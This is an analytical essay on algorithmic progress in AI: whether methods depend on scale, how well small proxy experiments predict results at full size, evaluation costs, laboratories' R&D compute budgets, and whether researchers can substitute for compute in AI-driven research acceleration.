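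His team also tested methods on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three compute-independent methods together gave about a 3.5-fold gain. Multi-query attention gave none, but it is meant to save memory when a trained model generates text, and the tests measured training loss. It was also the only method they tested that was classed as compute-dependent. The experiments therefore support the view that some methods help small models, but provide almost no evidence about whether others need large ones. Much of the classification is based on the literature, including information about which methods appear only in the largest models.

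The definitions cause another problem. In the MIT experiments, the Transformer helps at the smallest sizes and helps more as runs grow, which makes it compute-independent by Josephson's own wording.

Critics of the survey replied that the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in papers whose experiments took around 10¹⁹ operations. One H100 chip can do that many in a few hours, and the largest runs of 2025 used about ten million times as many. The reply seems right about how these ideas were first discovered but is less persuasive about their later development, since the versions in current models probably benefited from larger experiments. Large single advances are also the easiest to notice in small runs, so these three may not be typical.

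Josephson anticipated part of this objection. Tom Davidson of Forethought had argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson answered that "small" now means something different: an experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips is small for a leading laboratory, but almost nobody could have run it a few years earlier. On this view, laboratories need a lot of compute to discover methods, though far less than a frontier run takes, which is a more defensible claim than the one in his survey.

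The hardest case for small experiments is a method that starts out worse than the old one and overtakes it at larger scale. Suppose the new method's line is as steep relative to the old one's as the Transformer's is to the LSTM's, and the lines cross at 10²⁰ operations. At 10¹⁶, 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations, the new method uses about 36, 15 and 6 times as much compute as the old one would need for the same loss. A laboratory that tested only one of these sizes would reject the new method, but one that tested all three could see the gap closing and predict the crossing, using about 1% of the compute of a run at 10²⁰. But if each tenfold increase in compute closed the gap by only 5%, ordinary noise between runs would probably hide the trend.

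Forethought points out that growing compute also makes scale-dependent methods easier to notice. A new method usually competes with an old one that researchers have tuned for years, so a clumsy first implementation may lose the comparison if the new method's true advantage is 1.5-fold. If nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026, even a bad implementation at current scale might beat the LSTM 100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for a good one. Larger experiments can therefore make up for weaker judgement about which ideas deserve a careful test.

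### Whether larger runs did the work credited to researchers

On one reading of these results, growth in computing power produced much of what historical estimates call algorithmic progress. Excluding mixture-of-experts, the MIT figures imply that the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 77-fold at 2017 compute levels to about 1,700-fold at 2023 levels. Neither method changes in this comparison, so the 22-fold rise is due entirely to larger runs. An analyst who used the LSTM as the reference and attributed that rise to growing research staff would overestimate the returns to research.

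The appendix by Cunningham and colleagues illustrates the mechanism with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T. Suppose an old method has an A of 10 and a new one has an A of 1,000.

| Training compute, T | Capability with the new method | Compute the old method needs to match it | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 | none |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10× |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100× |

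The saving rises tenfold with every tenfold increase in compute, although the new method never changes. Capability with the new method equals T² until T reaches 1,000, and it would keep growing at the same rate up to that point even if research stopped. An analyst who assumes that capability depends on the product of efficiency and compute would still attribute half of its logarithmic growth to better algorithms. A test at a T of 10 also shows no difference between the methods, so in this model a laboratory needs compute to discover the improvement as well as to benefit from it.

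Real methods are much less extreme. The Transformer's measured advantage grows 2.4-fold, rather than tenfold, for each tenfold increase in compute, and it is visible in tiny models. Even a weaker effect would matter for the condition for self-sustaining acceleration described earlier. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly capability responds to better algorithms from its measured response to more training compute. They acknowledge that the two responses may differ if progress depends on scale. In their calibration, acceleration sustains itself if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds at least 15% to research effort. If capability responded only half as strongly to algorithms as to compute, the threshold would be about 31%.

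The 700-fold fall since 2019 in the compute needed to match GPT-2 is hard to reconcile with a strong version of this reading. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so replacing the LSTM contributed nothing to the fall. In the MIT accounting, the changes made since the Transformer multiply to a gain of about 16-fold, even using the higher measurement of their combined effect and including a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts and a threefold gain from data. Methods invented after 2023 must explain some of the difference, and GPT-2's original training run may have been inefficient. Even so, researchers seem to have found larger savings at a fixed and modest level of capability than the ablations would suggest.

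Researchers may instead have found methods suited to large scale because they expected larger runs. If so, even if the MIT measurements are all correct, they could be a poor guide to what the same researchers would have found with a fixed number of chips.

DeepSeek offers a partial example. Export controls limited its access to advanced chips, and the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 used about 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Josephson credits DeepSeek's strong results to a more compact attention mechanism, mixture-of-experts and lower-precision arithmetic. The company seems to have looked for such savings because chips were scarce. But Josephson also considers the most important of these methods compute-dependent, and 2.8 million GPU-hours is still a large run. The example therefore shows that a laboratory can adapt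 to having less compute, but not what it could do if its compute stopped growing.

Both readings can be true. Growth in compute can increase the gain from an old discovery, and the prospect of more growth can influence how researchers search for new ones. The experiments are good evidence for the first effect, at least in pretraining, but they can't measure the second because they test only methods that researchers chose to develop and keep.

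### Progress with a fixed amount of compute

Forethought considers what would happen to algorithmic progress if compute stopped growing. The first version of the MIT paper put the gain by 2025 at 21,400-fold relative to the LSTM. Forethought estimates that the gain would be 155-fold if compute were held at 10¹⁸ operations. Over the eight years from 2017, the first figure corresponds to a doubling about every seven months, and the second to a doubling about every thirteen months.

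The slower rate may still be too optimistic, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer. Without it, the scale-independent improvements the paper counts give a gain of about 2.6-fold, or a doubling roughly every six years. That figure understates what developers achieved, because it omits better data, tokenizers and post-training.

This history is a reason to expect slower progress on fixed hardware. Forethought adds that it could also make past progress a less reliable guide to future progress. If each level of compute makes new methods usable, the methods available at 10²⁷ operations may offer larger or smaller gains than those at 10¹⁸. If compute stopped growing later, at 10³², researchers might have many methods that nobody can use today. The argument that methods available at higher levels of compute will offer larger gains rests mostly on analogies, such as the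 claim that organising 10,000 people well brings greater gains than organising ten.

The same evidence bears on limits to the size of training runs. One proposed international agreement would cap them at 10²⁴ operations. Its proposers also want to restrict research, because they expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the cap would have 243 times as much effective compute after five years. If efficiency doubled only every thirteen months, the factor would be about 25, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. Forethought considers plans that instead let compute grow while trying to hold back algorithms. It argues that as runs get larger, scale-dependent methods save more compute and become easier to recognise, so it becomes harder to keep people from finding them.

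## Experiments on whether cheap tests predict results at full scale

Small experiments can give misleading results even when an improvement doesn't depend on scale. A published gain may come from the details of one team's code, a badly tuned baseline or a lucky random seed. Several teams have measured how often this happens by retesting published changes under equal conditions, or by testing the same set of changes at more than one model size. Their largest models have only one to three billion parameters, because repeated comparisons at frontier scale would cost too much.

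### Published changes to the Transformer

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) compared 51 variants of the Transformer with a standard version of 223 million parameters, using one codebase and nearly the same training settings. Most variants brought no meaningful gain. Only 15 finished with a lower loss than the standard version, a few of them by no more than the usual variation between random seeds. Most of the successful changes were minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase.

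Programming errors or poor settings could explain some of the failures. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct. The team also tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer. The best reduced the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still higher than the standard version's 2.182. This was only one variant, so tuning might have helped other variants succeed.

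The results are more encouraging for small tests than for published ideas. The winners included SwiGLU, RMSNorm and mixture-of-experts, which are now common in far larger models. The team also ran every variant five times for an eighth of the full training length. At that point, ten of the 15 eventual winners, including the eight with the lowest final losses, were ahead of the standard version.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 newer changes to the Transformer at 1.2 billion parameters and scored the models on 12 benchmarks. Six changes beat the standard model by more than two standard deviations of seed noise, and six did worse than it by the same margin. But if all 19 changes were useless, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be about 62%. After a correction for this, two improvements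 remained: Softpick, which sets small attention weights to zero, and HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalisation steps.

Even two may be too many, because the correction treats the seed noise as known exactly, although it was estimated from only three runs. For Softpick, the paper also reports a test that allows for this uncertainty, with a p-value of 0.005. Multiplied by 19, that becomes 0.10, which is above the usual threshold. Softpick's gain is still probably real, because two further runs averaged 49.2%, the same as the first, compared with 48.3% for the standard model.

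The team then trained 12 of the changes at three billion parameters. Seven of the eight that had looked promising again beat the standard model, while the eighth, HybridNorm, failed to train in all three attempts. The ranking of the seven changed a great deal. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and the change that had been sixth rose to first. Their average gain rose from 0.5 to 1.2 points, but all seven were compared with the same single run of the standard model. If that run was unusually poor, all seven gains would look larger than they are.

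Some methods may have failed mainly because of how they were tested. Attention Residuals, which Kimi K3 uses, lost about six points at both sizes. Other researchers have measured gains from variants of it in models with up to one billion parameters, so the shared code or settings probably didn't suit it. A laboratory that tests every idea with the same code and settings avoids giving new methods an unfair advantage, but it may reject some good ones.

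### Choosing training data

Small tests have been more reliable for choosing training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from four million to one billion parameters. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better one-billion-parameter model. The ranking at 150 million parameters was correct for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Training a model of that size took about 2% of the compute needed for one of the largest.

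If the scores are jointly normal, ranking 80% of pairs correctly corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. By the search model's formula, a laboratory that uses this test to pick the best of 25 datasets gets about 81% of the gain it would get from testing them all at full size. The 25 small runs together use about half as much compute as one large run.

The datasets in this study differ a lot, ranging from lightly filtered web text to heavily selected educational pages. A laboratory that compares refinements of its own best dataset has a harder time picking the better one, because the candidates are more alike. If the differences in quality were half as large and the test's errors stayed the same size, the share of correct choices would fall from 80% to about 69%. Each wrong choice would also do less harm, since the dataset chosen would be closer in quality to the better one.

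Training settings are a more worrying source of error. *DataDecide* set the learning rate at each model size by a general rule, whereas a laboratory may tune its final run to its chosen dataset. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that slight changes to the learning rate can change which dataset appears better. The paper proposes using very small learning rates in proxy runs, but argues that researchers should eventually optimise data and settings together.

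### Noise and better measures

Averaging over many benchmarks removes much of the noise. In Zhao and colleagues' three standard runs, the average score on 12 benchmarks had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a laboratory would then need about three runs of each method to reliably detect a gain of 0.5 points, and about 17 to detect a gain of 0.2 points. Scores on single benchmarks are noisier. In *DataDecide*, their standard deviation across seeds was as high as two points, even for models with one billion parameters.

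A useful benchmark has low noise relative to the differences it shows between models. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (saved copies from the end of training). Both are divided by the average score. HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, has little noise, but models trained on different datasets get nearly the same score on it. Scores on the science questions in ARC-Challenge are noisy but differ widely between datasets. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise correlated at 0.79 with the share of dataset pairs that small models ranked in the same order as large models. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted that share well.

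Variation between checkpoints can be used to estimate noise without extra training. To test whether this could replace repeated runs, the team trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between these runs also varied more between checkpoints (R² of 0.82 and 0.86).

When researchers used models with 60 million parameters to predict the ranking at one billion, averaging the scores of the last checkpoints raised the share of correct choices from 68.9% to 71.3%. Using only 16 subjects from MMLU also gave better decisions than using the full test, apparently because some of the other subjects are badly made. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, half were also among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratio.

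The largest improvement came from changing what the test measures. Accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, so it misses progress too small to change the answer. Bits per byte instead measures the probability a model gives to the correct answer. The table shows how often models with 150 million parameters ranked two datasets in the same order as models with one billion.

| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
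|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Minerva MATH | 51.0% | 90.0% |

Part of this improvement may come from an easier target, because the calculation uses the same measure for small and large models, while a laboratory cares whether the large model solves the problem. When Magnusson and colleagues kept accuracy as the target and changed the measure only for the small models, programming tests went from nearly useless to about 80% correct choices, but mathematics tests stayed close to chance. The mathematics result in the table is therefore probably a poor guide to which large model will solve more problems.

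Where answer probabilities work, they can greatly reduce the compute a test needs. With them, several benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and two programming tests, were more than 80% predictable using 0.01% of the large model's compute, roughly enough to train a model of ten million parameters. Reaching 80% with ordinary accuracy took about 2%. This suggests a saving of around 200-fold, but the comparison is rough because the 2% figure is for an average of ten benchmarks. In tests that used more than about a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy tended to predict better.

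Loss on general text is another smooth measure, but it can rise only slightly when benchmark scores fall sharply. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, replacing the softmax function in attention with a sigmoid raised loss by only 2.4% but lowered the benchmark average by 16 points. Another attention change raised loss by 3% and lowered the average by six points.

### Speed-ups that shrink in larger models

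Papers introducing new optimizers often claim training speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these alternatives on models of 130 to 520 million parameters, and the most promising ones at 1.2 billion.

Much of the claimed gain came from poorly tuned baselines. Several papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3. On a model of 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. Someone who tuned a new optimizer but not AdamW could therefore report that the new one was twice as fast, even if it had no advantage. The best settings also differ between optimizers, with a best weight decay of about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

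Wen's team tuned every optimizer by changing one setting at a time until no change lowered the loss further. With this tuning, no alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the leading alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast and no longer improved benchmark scores over AdamW's. If a trend fitted to these results holds, Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion parameters.

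Short runs also gave misleading rankings. Muon was best when models trained on one to four times the standard amount of data for their size, but two other optimizers, Soap and Kron, overtook it at eight times. The loss curves of different optimizers could also cross several times during training as the learning rate fell towards the end, so a laboratory that stopped its tests early to save compute could easily choose the wrong optimizer.

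The forecast for Muon is hard to reconcile with its use in the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) attributes consistent gains for Muon's family of optimizers to transferring hyperparameters correctly between model sizes. Wen's team predicted the hyperparameters for its 1.2-billion-parameter models from smaller models, and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. If the prediction was less accurate for Muon, poor tuning could explain some of the decline.

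### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A laboratory can't try dozens of learning rates on a full-size model, so it needs a rule for adjusting the best value from a small one. The best-known rule is maximal update parametrization, or μP. With AdamW, a training step moves each weight by an amount that depends mainly on the learning rate. Each output of a layer is a sum over all the layer's inputs, and the changes to the weights tend to push that sum in the same direction. Doubling the number of inputs therefore roughly doubles the effect of one step on the output.

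μP cancels this effect by dividing the learning rate of the inner layers by their width and adjusting the starting weights to match. A laboratory can find the best learning rate for a network of width 256 and then use a sixteenth of it at width 4,096. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) credits this method, called μTransfer, with carrying settings between widths without a new search.

The rule concerns width, but the best learning rate also depends on other things, such as the length of training. Wen and colleagues describe a competing study that carried learning rates over from small models to one with 720 million parameters. In their own searches at 520 million parameters, Wen and colleagues found that the best learning rates were about four times as high. The two studies disagreed about which optimizers were best, but they also differed in batch sizes and other choices.

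A new optimizer needs its own rule for scaling the learning rate with width. Muon already controls the size of its updates, so its learning rate should scale with the square root of the ratio of a layer's outputs to its inputs. If a layer has equal numbers of each, its learning rate should stay the same as the network widens. If a laboratory applied AdamW's rule to Muon in the example above, the learning rate would be 16 times too low at the larger width, and Muon would appear to stop working at scale.

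HybridNorm may have failed for a similar reason. Zhao and colleagues made their larger model 50% wider and four layers deeper but kept the same learning rate, which μP would have cut by a third. They attribute the failure to a known instability in deep networks but acknowledge that other settings might prevent it.

Wen's team used a fitted trend instead of a theoretical rule. It modelled the best value of each important setting as

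h = αN^(−A) D^(−B) + β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other constants come from fitting 12 combinations of the two. For AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best that a full search found. That difference is worth perhaps 1% or 2% of compute, small enough for most comparisons but not negligible beside a speed-up of 10%.

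Laboratories can fit trends to results as well as to settings. In principle, this should work better than a test at one size, because it can reveal a method that does worse at small sizes but catches up at larger ones. *DataDecide* tried eight versions. The main one fits loss as a decreasing power of compute, then accuracy as an S-shaped function of loss. None of the eight was better for choosing datasets than ranking them at one size with the same total compute. The datasets' curves often seemed to cross, but it was hard to tell real crossings from noise.

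Fitted trends can be accurate enough to plan a training run but too rough to choose between methods. Heineman and colleagues used models of up to one billion parameters to predict the scores of a model with 13 billion. The error was 4.3% of the true score on MMLU and 38.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Errors of that size would make it impossible to separate two methods that differ by 1%, unless the errors were nearly the same for both. Fitted trends are most useful when their slopes differ as much as those of the LSTM and the Transformer.

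### The cost of evaluation

Measuring what a trained model can do may also be expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, collects published costs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models on nine benchmarks. The average run cost less than $2, but one pass through the GAIA benchmark with a leading model can cost $2,829. Running everything eight times to measure reliability would raise the total to about $320,000.

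Some benchmarks require researchers to train a model in order to evaluate it. The Well is a collection of 16 datasets of scientific simulations, such as fluid flows and exploding stars. To score one new network design, researchers train it on each dataset for 12 hours at each of five learning rates. These 80 runs take 960 hours on an H100 chip, which costs about $2,400 at the article's prices. They use roughly three times as much compute as Hugging Face's standard proxy test for language models.

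Researchers can often cut the compute needed for tests made of fixed questions by a factor of 100 to 200 and still get almost the same ranking of models, because most questions add little information about which model is better. For agent benchmarks, the largest reported reduction is a factor of two to 3.5. There is no general method for benchmarks that involve training.

These sums are tiny compared with the cost of a frontier training run, which the article puts at $50 million to $100 million. They matter more in a search, where a laboratory has to evaluate every candidate. Even simple tests add up over many checkpoints. The article cites a finding that evaluating all the checkpoints of Pythia, a family of small research models, might cost more than training the models. Averaging over checkpoints therefore saves training runs but adds evaluation costs.

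### Why agents and reinforcement learning are harder to test

Pretraining loss takes unusually little compute to measure precisely. A model makes a prediction for every token, so a million tokens of test text provide a million small measurements. An agent that works on a task for an hour often provides only one measurement, which is whether it succeeded. On a benchmark of 50 programming problems, an agent that solves half of them has a standard error of about seven points from the choice of problems alone. Reducing that to 1.6 points, the figure for Hugging Face's 1,000-question tests, would take 1,000 problems. At the highest cost the Hugging Face article lists for such a benchmark, testing each method would cost $32,000.

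Long tasks also hide progress in weak models. If an agent must get all 50 steps of a task right, it almost never succeeds when it is 80% reliable at each step, succeeds about once in 200 attempts at 90%, and succeeds 60% of the time at 99%. The 80% and 90% agents would both score zero on a small test, although the second makes half as many mistakes. Scoring each step separately would reveal the difference, but many tasks have no agreed list of correct steps. Bits per byte has the same limitation, since it needs a reference answer.

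Reinforcement learning has these problems too, because it learns from the same kind of score. It also works only on models that already succeed sometimes, so a laboratory can't shrink the model as far as it can in pretraining. The laboratory can use shorter runs or easier tasks instead, but none of the controlled studies above measured whether results from these predict the results of a full run.

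Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, an opinion essay, argues that simple scores are a poor guide to post-training in general. In work on the Tülu 3 model, a small set of synthetic examples meant to teach instruction-following also improved mathematics and reasoning. A test of instruction-following alone would have missed that benefit, though one example doesn't show how common such surprises are.

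### Which improvements small tests can find

The studies differ greatly in how much cheaper the small test was than the large run it was meant to predict.

| Study | Small test's share of the large run's compute | What carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Narang and colleagues, Transformer variants | 12.5% | 10 of 15 eventual winners were already ahead |
| Magnusson and colleagues, datasets | 2% | Right choice in about 80% of pairs |
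| Wen and colleagues, optimizers | 1% | Leading optimizers stayed ahead, but speed-ups fell from 1.4 to 1.1 times |
| Zhao and colleagues, Transformer changes | 40% | Seven of eight promising changes still helped; one failed to train |

Small tests seem good enough to choose between clearly different datasets and to rule out seriously harmful changes. They can also detect large gains from changes in architecture, as they did with mixture-of-experts. They are much worse at ranking several modest improvements. This weakness matters most if progress comes from many small gains.

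Instability is a different problem because even a large test can miss it. HybridNorm passed a test with 40% of the compute and then failed completely. Laboratories probably can't avoid tests close to the final size for changes that affect stability, but they need far fewer of these than of proxy tests.

All of this evidence comes from models trained with far less compute than frontier models. The largest runs in *DataDecide* used about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the largest runs of 2025. If a good test must use a fixed share of the final run's compute, such as 2%, a test for a run of 10²⁶ operations would need almost 3,000 times as much compute as those *DataDecide* runs, and tests would need more compute as models grew. But if the test model only has to exceed a fixed size, such as a billion parameters, the same chips could run as many useful tests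 next year as they do now. The published experiments cover too narrow a range of model sizes to show which is closer to the truth.

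## What laboratories spend, and whether researchers can replace computing power

AI developers use far more computing power to work out how to train a model than to train the version they release. But budgets alone can't show how easily labour can replace computing power, that is, whether more or better researchers could manage with fewer experiments. The main attempt to measure this at AI laboratories produced opposite results under two ways of counting experiments.

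### Where the computing power goes

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, compared with $1.8 billion on running models for users. Final training runs accounted for about a tenth of the $5 billion, and most of that probably went on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that model's cost from the likely cluster size (40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values together give $130 million and the high values $1.2 billion, so the true share could be anywhere from a few per cent to about a quarter.

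Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. They estimated the cost of each final run from its number of operations, the chips' probable speed, and their rental price. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, had direct records for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's family of open models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

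| Developer | R&D compute | Share outside final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 90% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 88% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 77% |
| Olmo 3 | 8.3 million GPU-hours, or roughly $13–25 million at the same rental prices | 82% |

Work outside the final runs includes more than experiments. For the three companies, the last column covers everything left after subtracting final runs, including generating synthetic data and training models that the company never released. The Olmo 3 figure covers searches for good settings, failed runs, tests of data mixtures and ablations. It leaves out 4.9 million GPU-hours that the team used to generate synthetic data on a different type of chip.

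The shares also measure money or chip time, not operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If final runs account for 10% of spending but perform twice as many operations per dollar, they perform about 18% of all operations.

A high development share may also mean that the final run used little compute. For Olmo 3, development took 68.5% of the compute for pretraining but more than 91% for every stage of post-training. The share reached 97.1% for a stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, because the final runs were small and the team tried many versions. Morrison and colleagues compare their 82% with about 50% for the institute's earlier models. But the earlier figure covers a process focused on pretraining, so 68.5% is the closer comparison.

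OpenAI's R&D budget was about 35 times MiniMax's, but OpenAI spent at least as large a share of it outside its final runs. If useful tests had a fixed size, a richer laboratory could run all the tests it wanted and put a larger share into the final run. The budgets are more consistent with useful tests that grow with the final run. But the budgets would also look like this if laboratories found uses for whatever chips they had.

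Epoch AI concludes that companies behind the frontier still have to pay for experiments, even though they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax's lower share fits the idea that such companies experiment less because they can copy what has worked elsewhere, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and MiniMax's would rise to about 88% if the calculation left out the final runs of its video models. OpenAI's figures may be out of date, since according to Epoch AI the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

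### Why a large share doesn't prove a bottleneck

Cunningham and colleagues weight each input to research effort by its share of research spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds, 1% more compute adds 0.67% to research effort and 1% more labour adds 0.33%.

Compute therefore matters a great deal at the margin, but the spending shares don't show what would happen if labour rose tenfold. A laboratory might spend heavily on compute because nothing can replace it, or because compute has become cheap enough to replace labour, for example by trying many settings automatically instead of paying someone to think about them. The shares could be the same in both cases, but only in the first would there be a ceiling on what extra labour could achieve.

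### How the ceiling depends on σ

Economists usually describe substitution with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

R = [aE^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here R is research effort, E is experiment compute, L is labour, and a is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1−ρ). R, E and L all equal 1 today, so R is the laboratory's research effort as a multiple of today's.

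Tom Davidson of Forethought works through a case with equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. With ten times the labour and the same compute, L^ρ is 10^(−0.2), or 0.63. The average of 0.63 and 1 is 0.815, and raising that to the power −5 gives an R of 2.8. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ falls to zero and R approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32. Davidson treats R as the pace of progress, which is right if λ in the Jones equation is 1.

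| σ (ρ) | Twice the labour | Ten times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (−1) | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 (−0.4) | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 (−0.2) | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 (−0.1) | 1.41 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 (0) | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

Small differences in σ greatly change the ceiling but barely change the gain from doubling labour. Davidson concludes that any ρ between −0.2 and 0 gives similar results until labour has risen by several orders of magnitude. That seems to overstate the similarity slightly, since with 1,000 times the labour, research effort is already three times as high at one end of his range as at the other.

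The ceiling is very sensitive to the weights, though he also describes them as less important than ρ. It equals a^(1/ρ), where a is the weight on compute. At a ρ of −0.2, raising that weight from a half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6, while lowering it to a third raises the ceiling to 243. Using the spending shares above as weights would therefore give a much lower ceiling than Davidson's example suggests.

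### Reasons to expect easier substitution in AI research

Researchers at Epoch AI had argued that a shortage of compute would soon stop a feedback loop of AI-driven research. As an example, they cited an estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. Davidson was told that estimates of ρ, a related parameter, range from −1.2 to −0.15 across the economy. He gives several reasons to treat these estimates as a weak guide to AI.

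Most such estimates measure effects over a year or so, and estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. Davidson borrows Jones's explanation that a firm with a sudden surplus of labour can't use it well at first, but eventually finds production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. A laboratory with millions of AI researchers might likewise reorganise its work around small experiments and careful analysis. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could do this in days or weeks, although they would still have to find out whether the new methods produced reliable results.

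The estimates also come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of adding workers rather than of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, no improvement in labour could make progress more than 5.7 times as fast, so that guess is incompatible with the manufacturing estimate.

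His own range for ρ rests mostly on his judgement about the ceiling. He considers a maximum speed-up below ten implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible, because abundant labour could shrink experiments, stop unpromising ones early, optimise every part of the software and generate better ideas. A ceiling above 30 requires a ρ above about −0.2 if compute and labour have equal weights, or above −0.12 if compute has a weight of two-thirds. A sceptic who finds a tenfold limit believable therefore has no reason to accept his range.

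Davidson's strongest argument is probably that a laboratory can choose among routes to better AI. If developing new architectures requires large experiments but improving prompts or data doesn't, researchers can move to the work that is least limited by compute. The production function assumes a single kind of research, so it can't represent this choice. But the routes that need less compute may have their own diminishing returns, and then moving to them would only postpone the limit.

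Overall, Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year on fixed hardware.

### Opposite answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations between 2014 and 2024, each covering one laboratory in one year. If laboratories minimise costs, the production function implies

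ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory raises its compute per employee by σ%. A strong response means that the two inputs are easy to substitute.

With raw compute as the input, the estimate of σ was 2.58. If labour and compute had equal weights, ten times the labour would then raise research effort 4.6-fold, and adding more labour could raise it without limit. When Whitfill and Wu instead used the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run as the input, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

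The estimates differ because computing has become cheaper while frontier experiments have become more expensive. Suppose wages double, the price of an operation falls to a tenth, staff grows tenfold, and compute for both final runs and research grows a thousandfold. The price of labour relative to compute rises 20-fold, and compute per employee rises 100-fold. The implied elasticity of substitution, σ, is ln 100 / ln 20, or about 1.5.

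In the same example, an experiment the size of a final run now costs 100 times as much, because it uses 1,000 times as many operations, each at a tenth of the price. Relative to wages, these experiments have become 50 times as expensive. The laboratory can afford as many of them as before, but shares them among ten times as many people. The implied σ is now ln 10 / ln 50, or 0.6, although the laboratory's behaviour is the same in both calculations.

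Different samples and methods mostly give the same contrast. The estimates are 1.49 and −0.77 with data from 2020 onwards, and 2.30 and −0.01 with DeepMind alone. Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but another way of calculating the price of compute lowers the raw-compute estimate to 0.89, which is below 1, though the difference is not statistically significant. This makes the evidence for easy substitution less solid.

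The data are also rough. Staff counts include people who don't do research, many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the researchers had to guess which chips each laboratory was using.

### The missing figure for research compute

No laboratory publishes yearly figures for its research compute. Whitfill and Wu started from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every laboratory in every year. That assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments each laboratory could run constant over time. They acknowledge that their estimate for frontier experiments could be badly wrong as a result.

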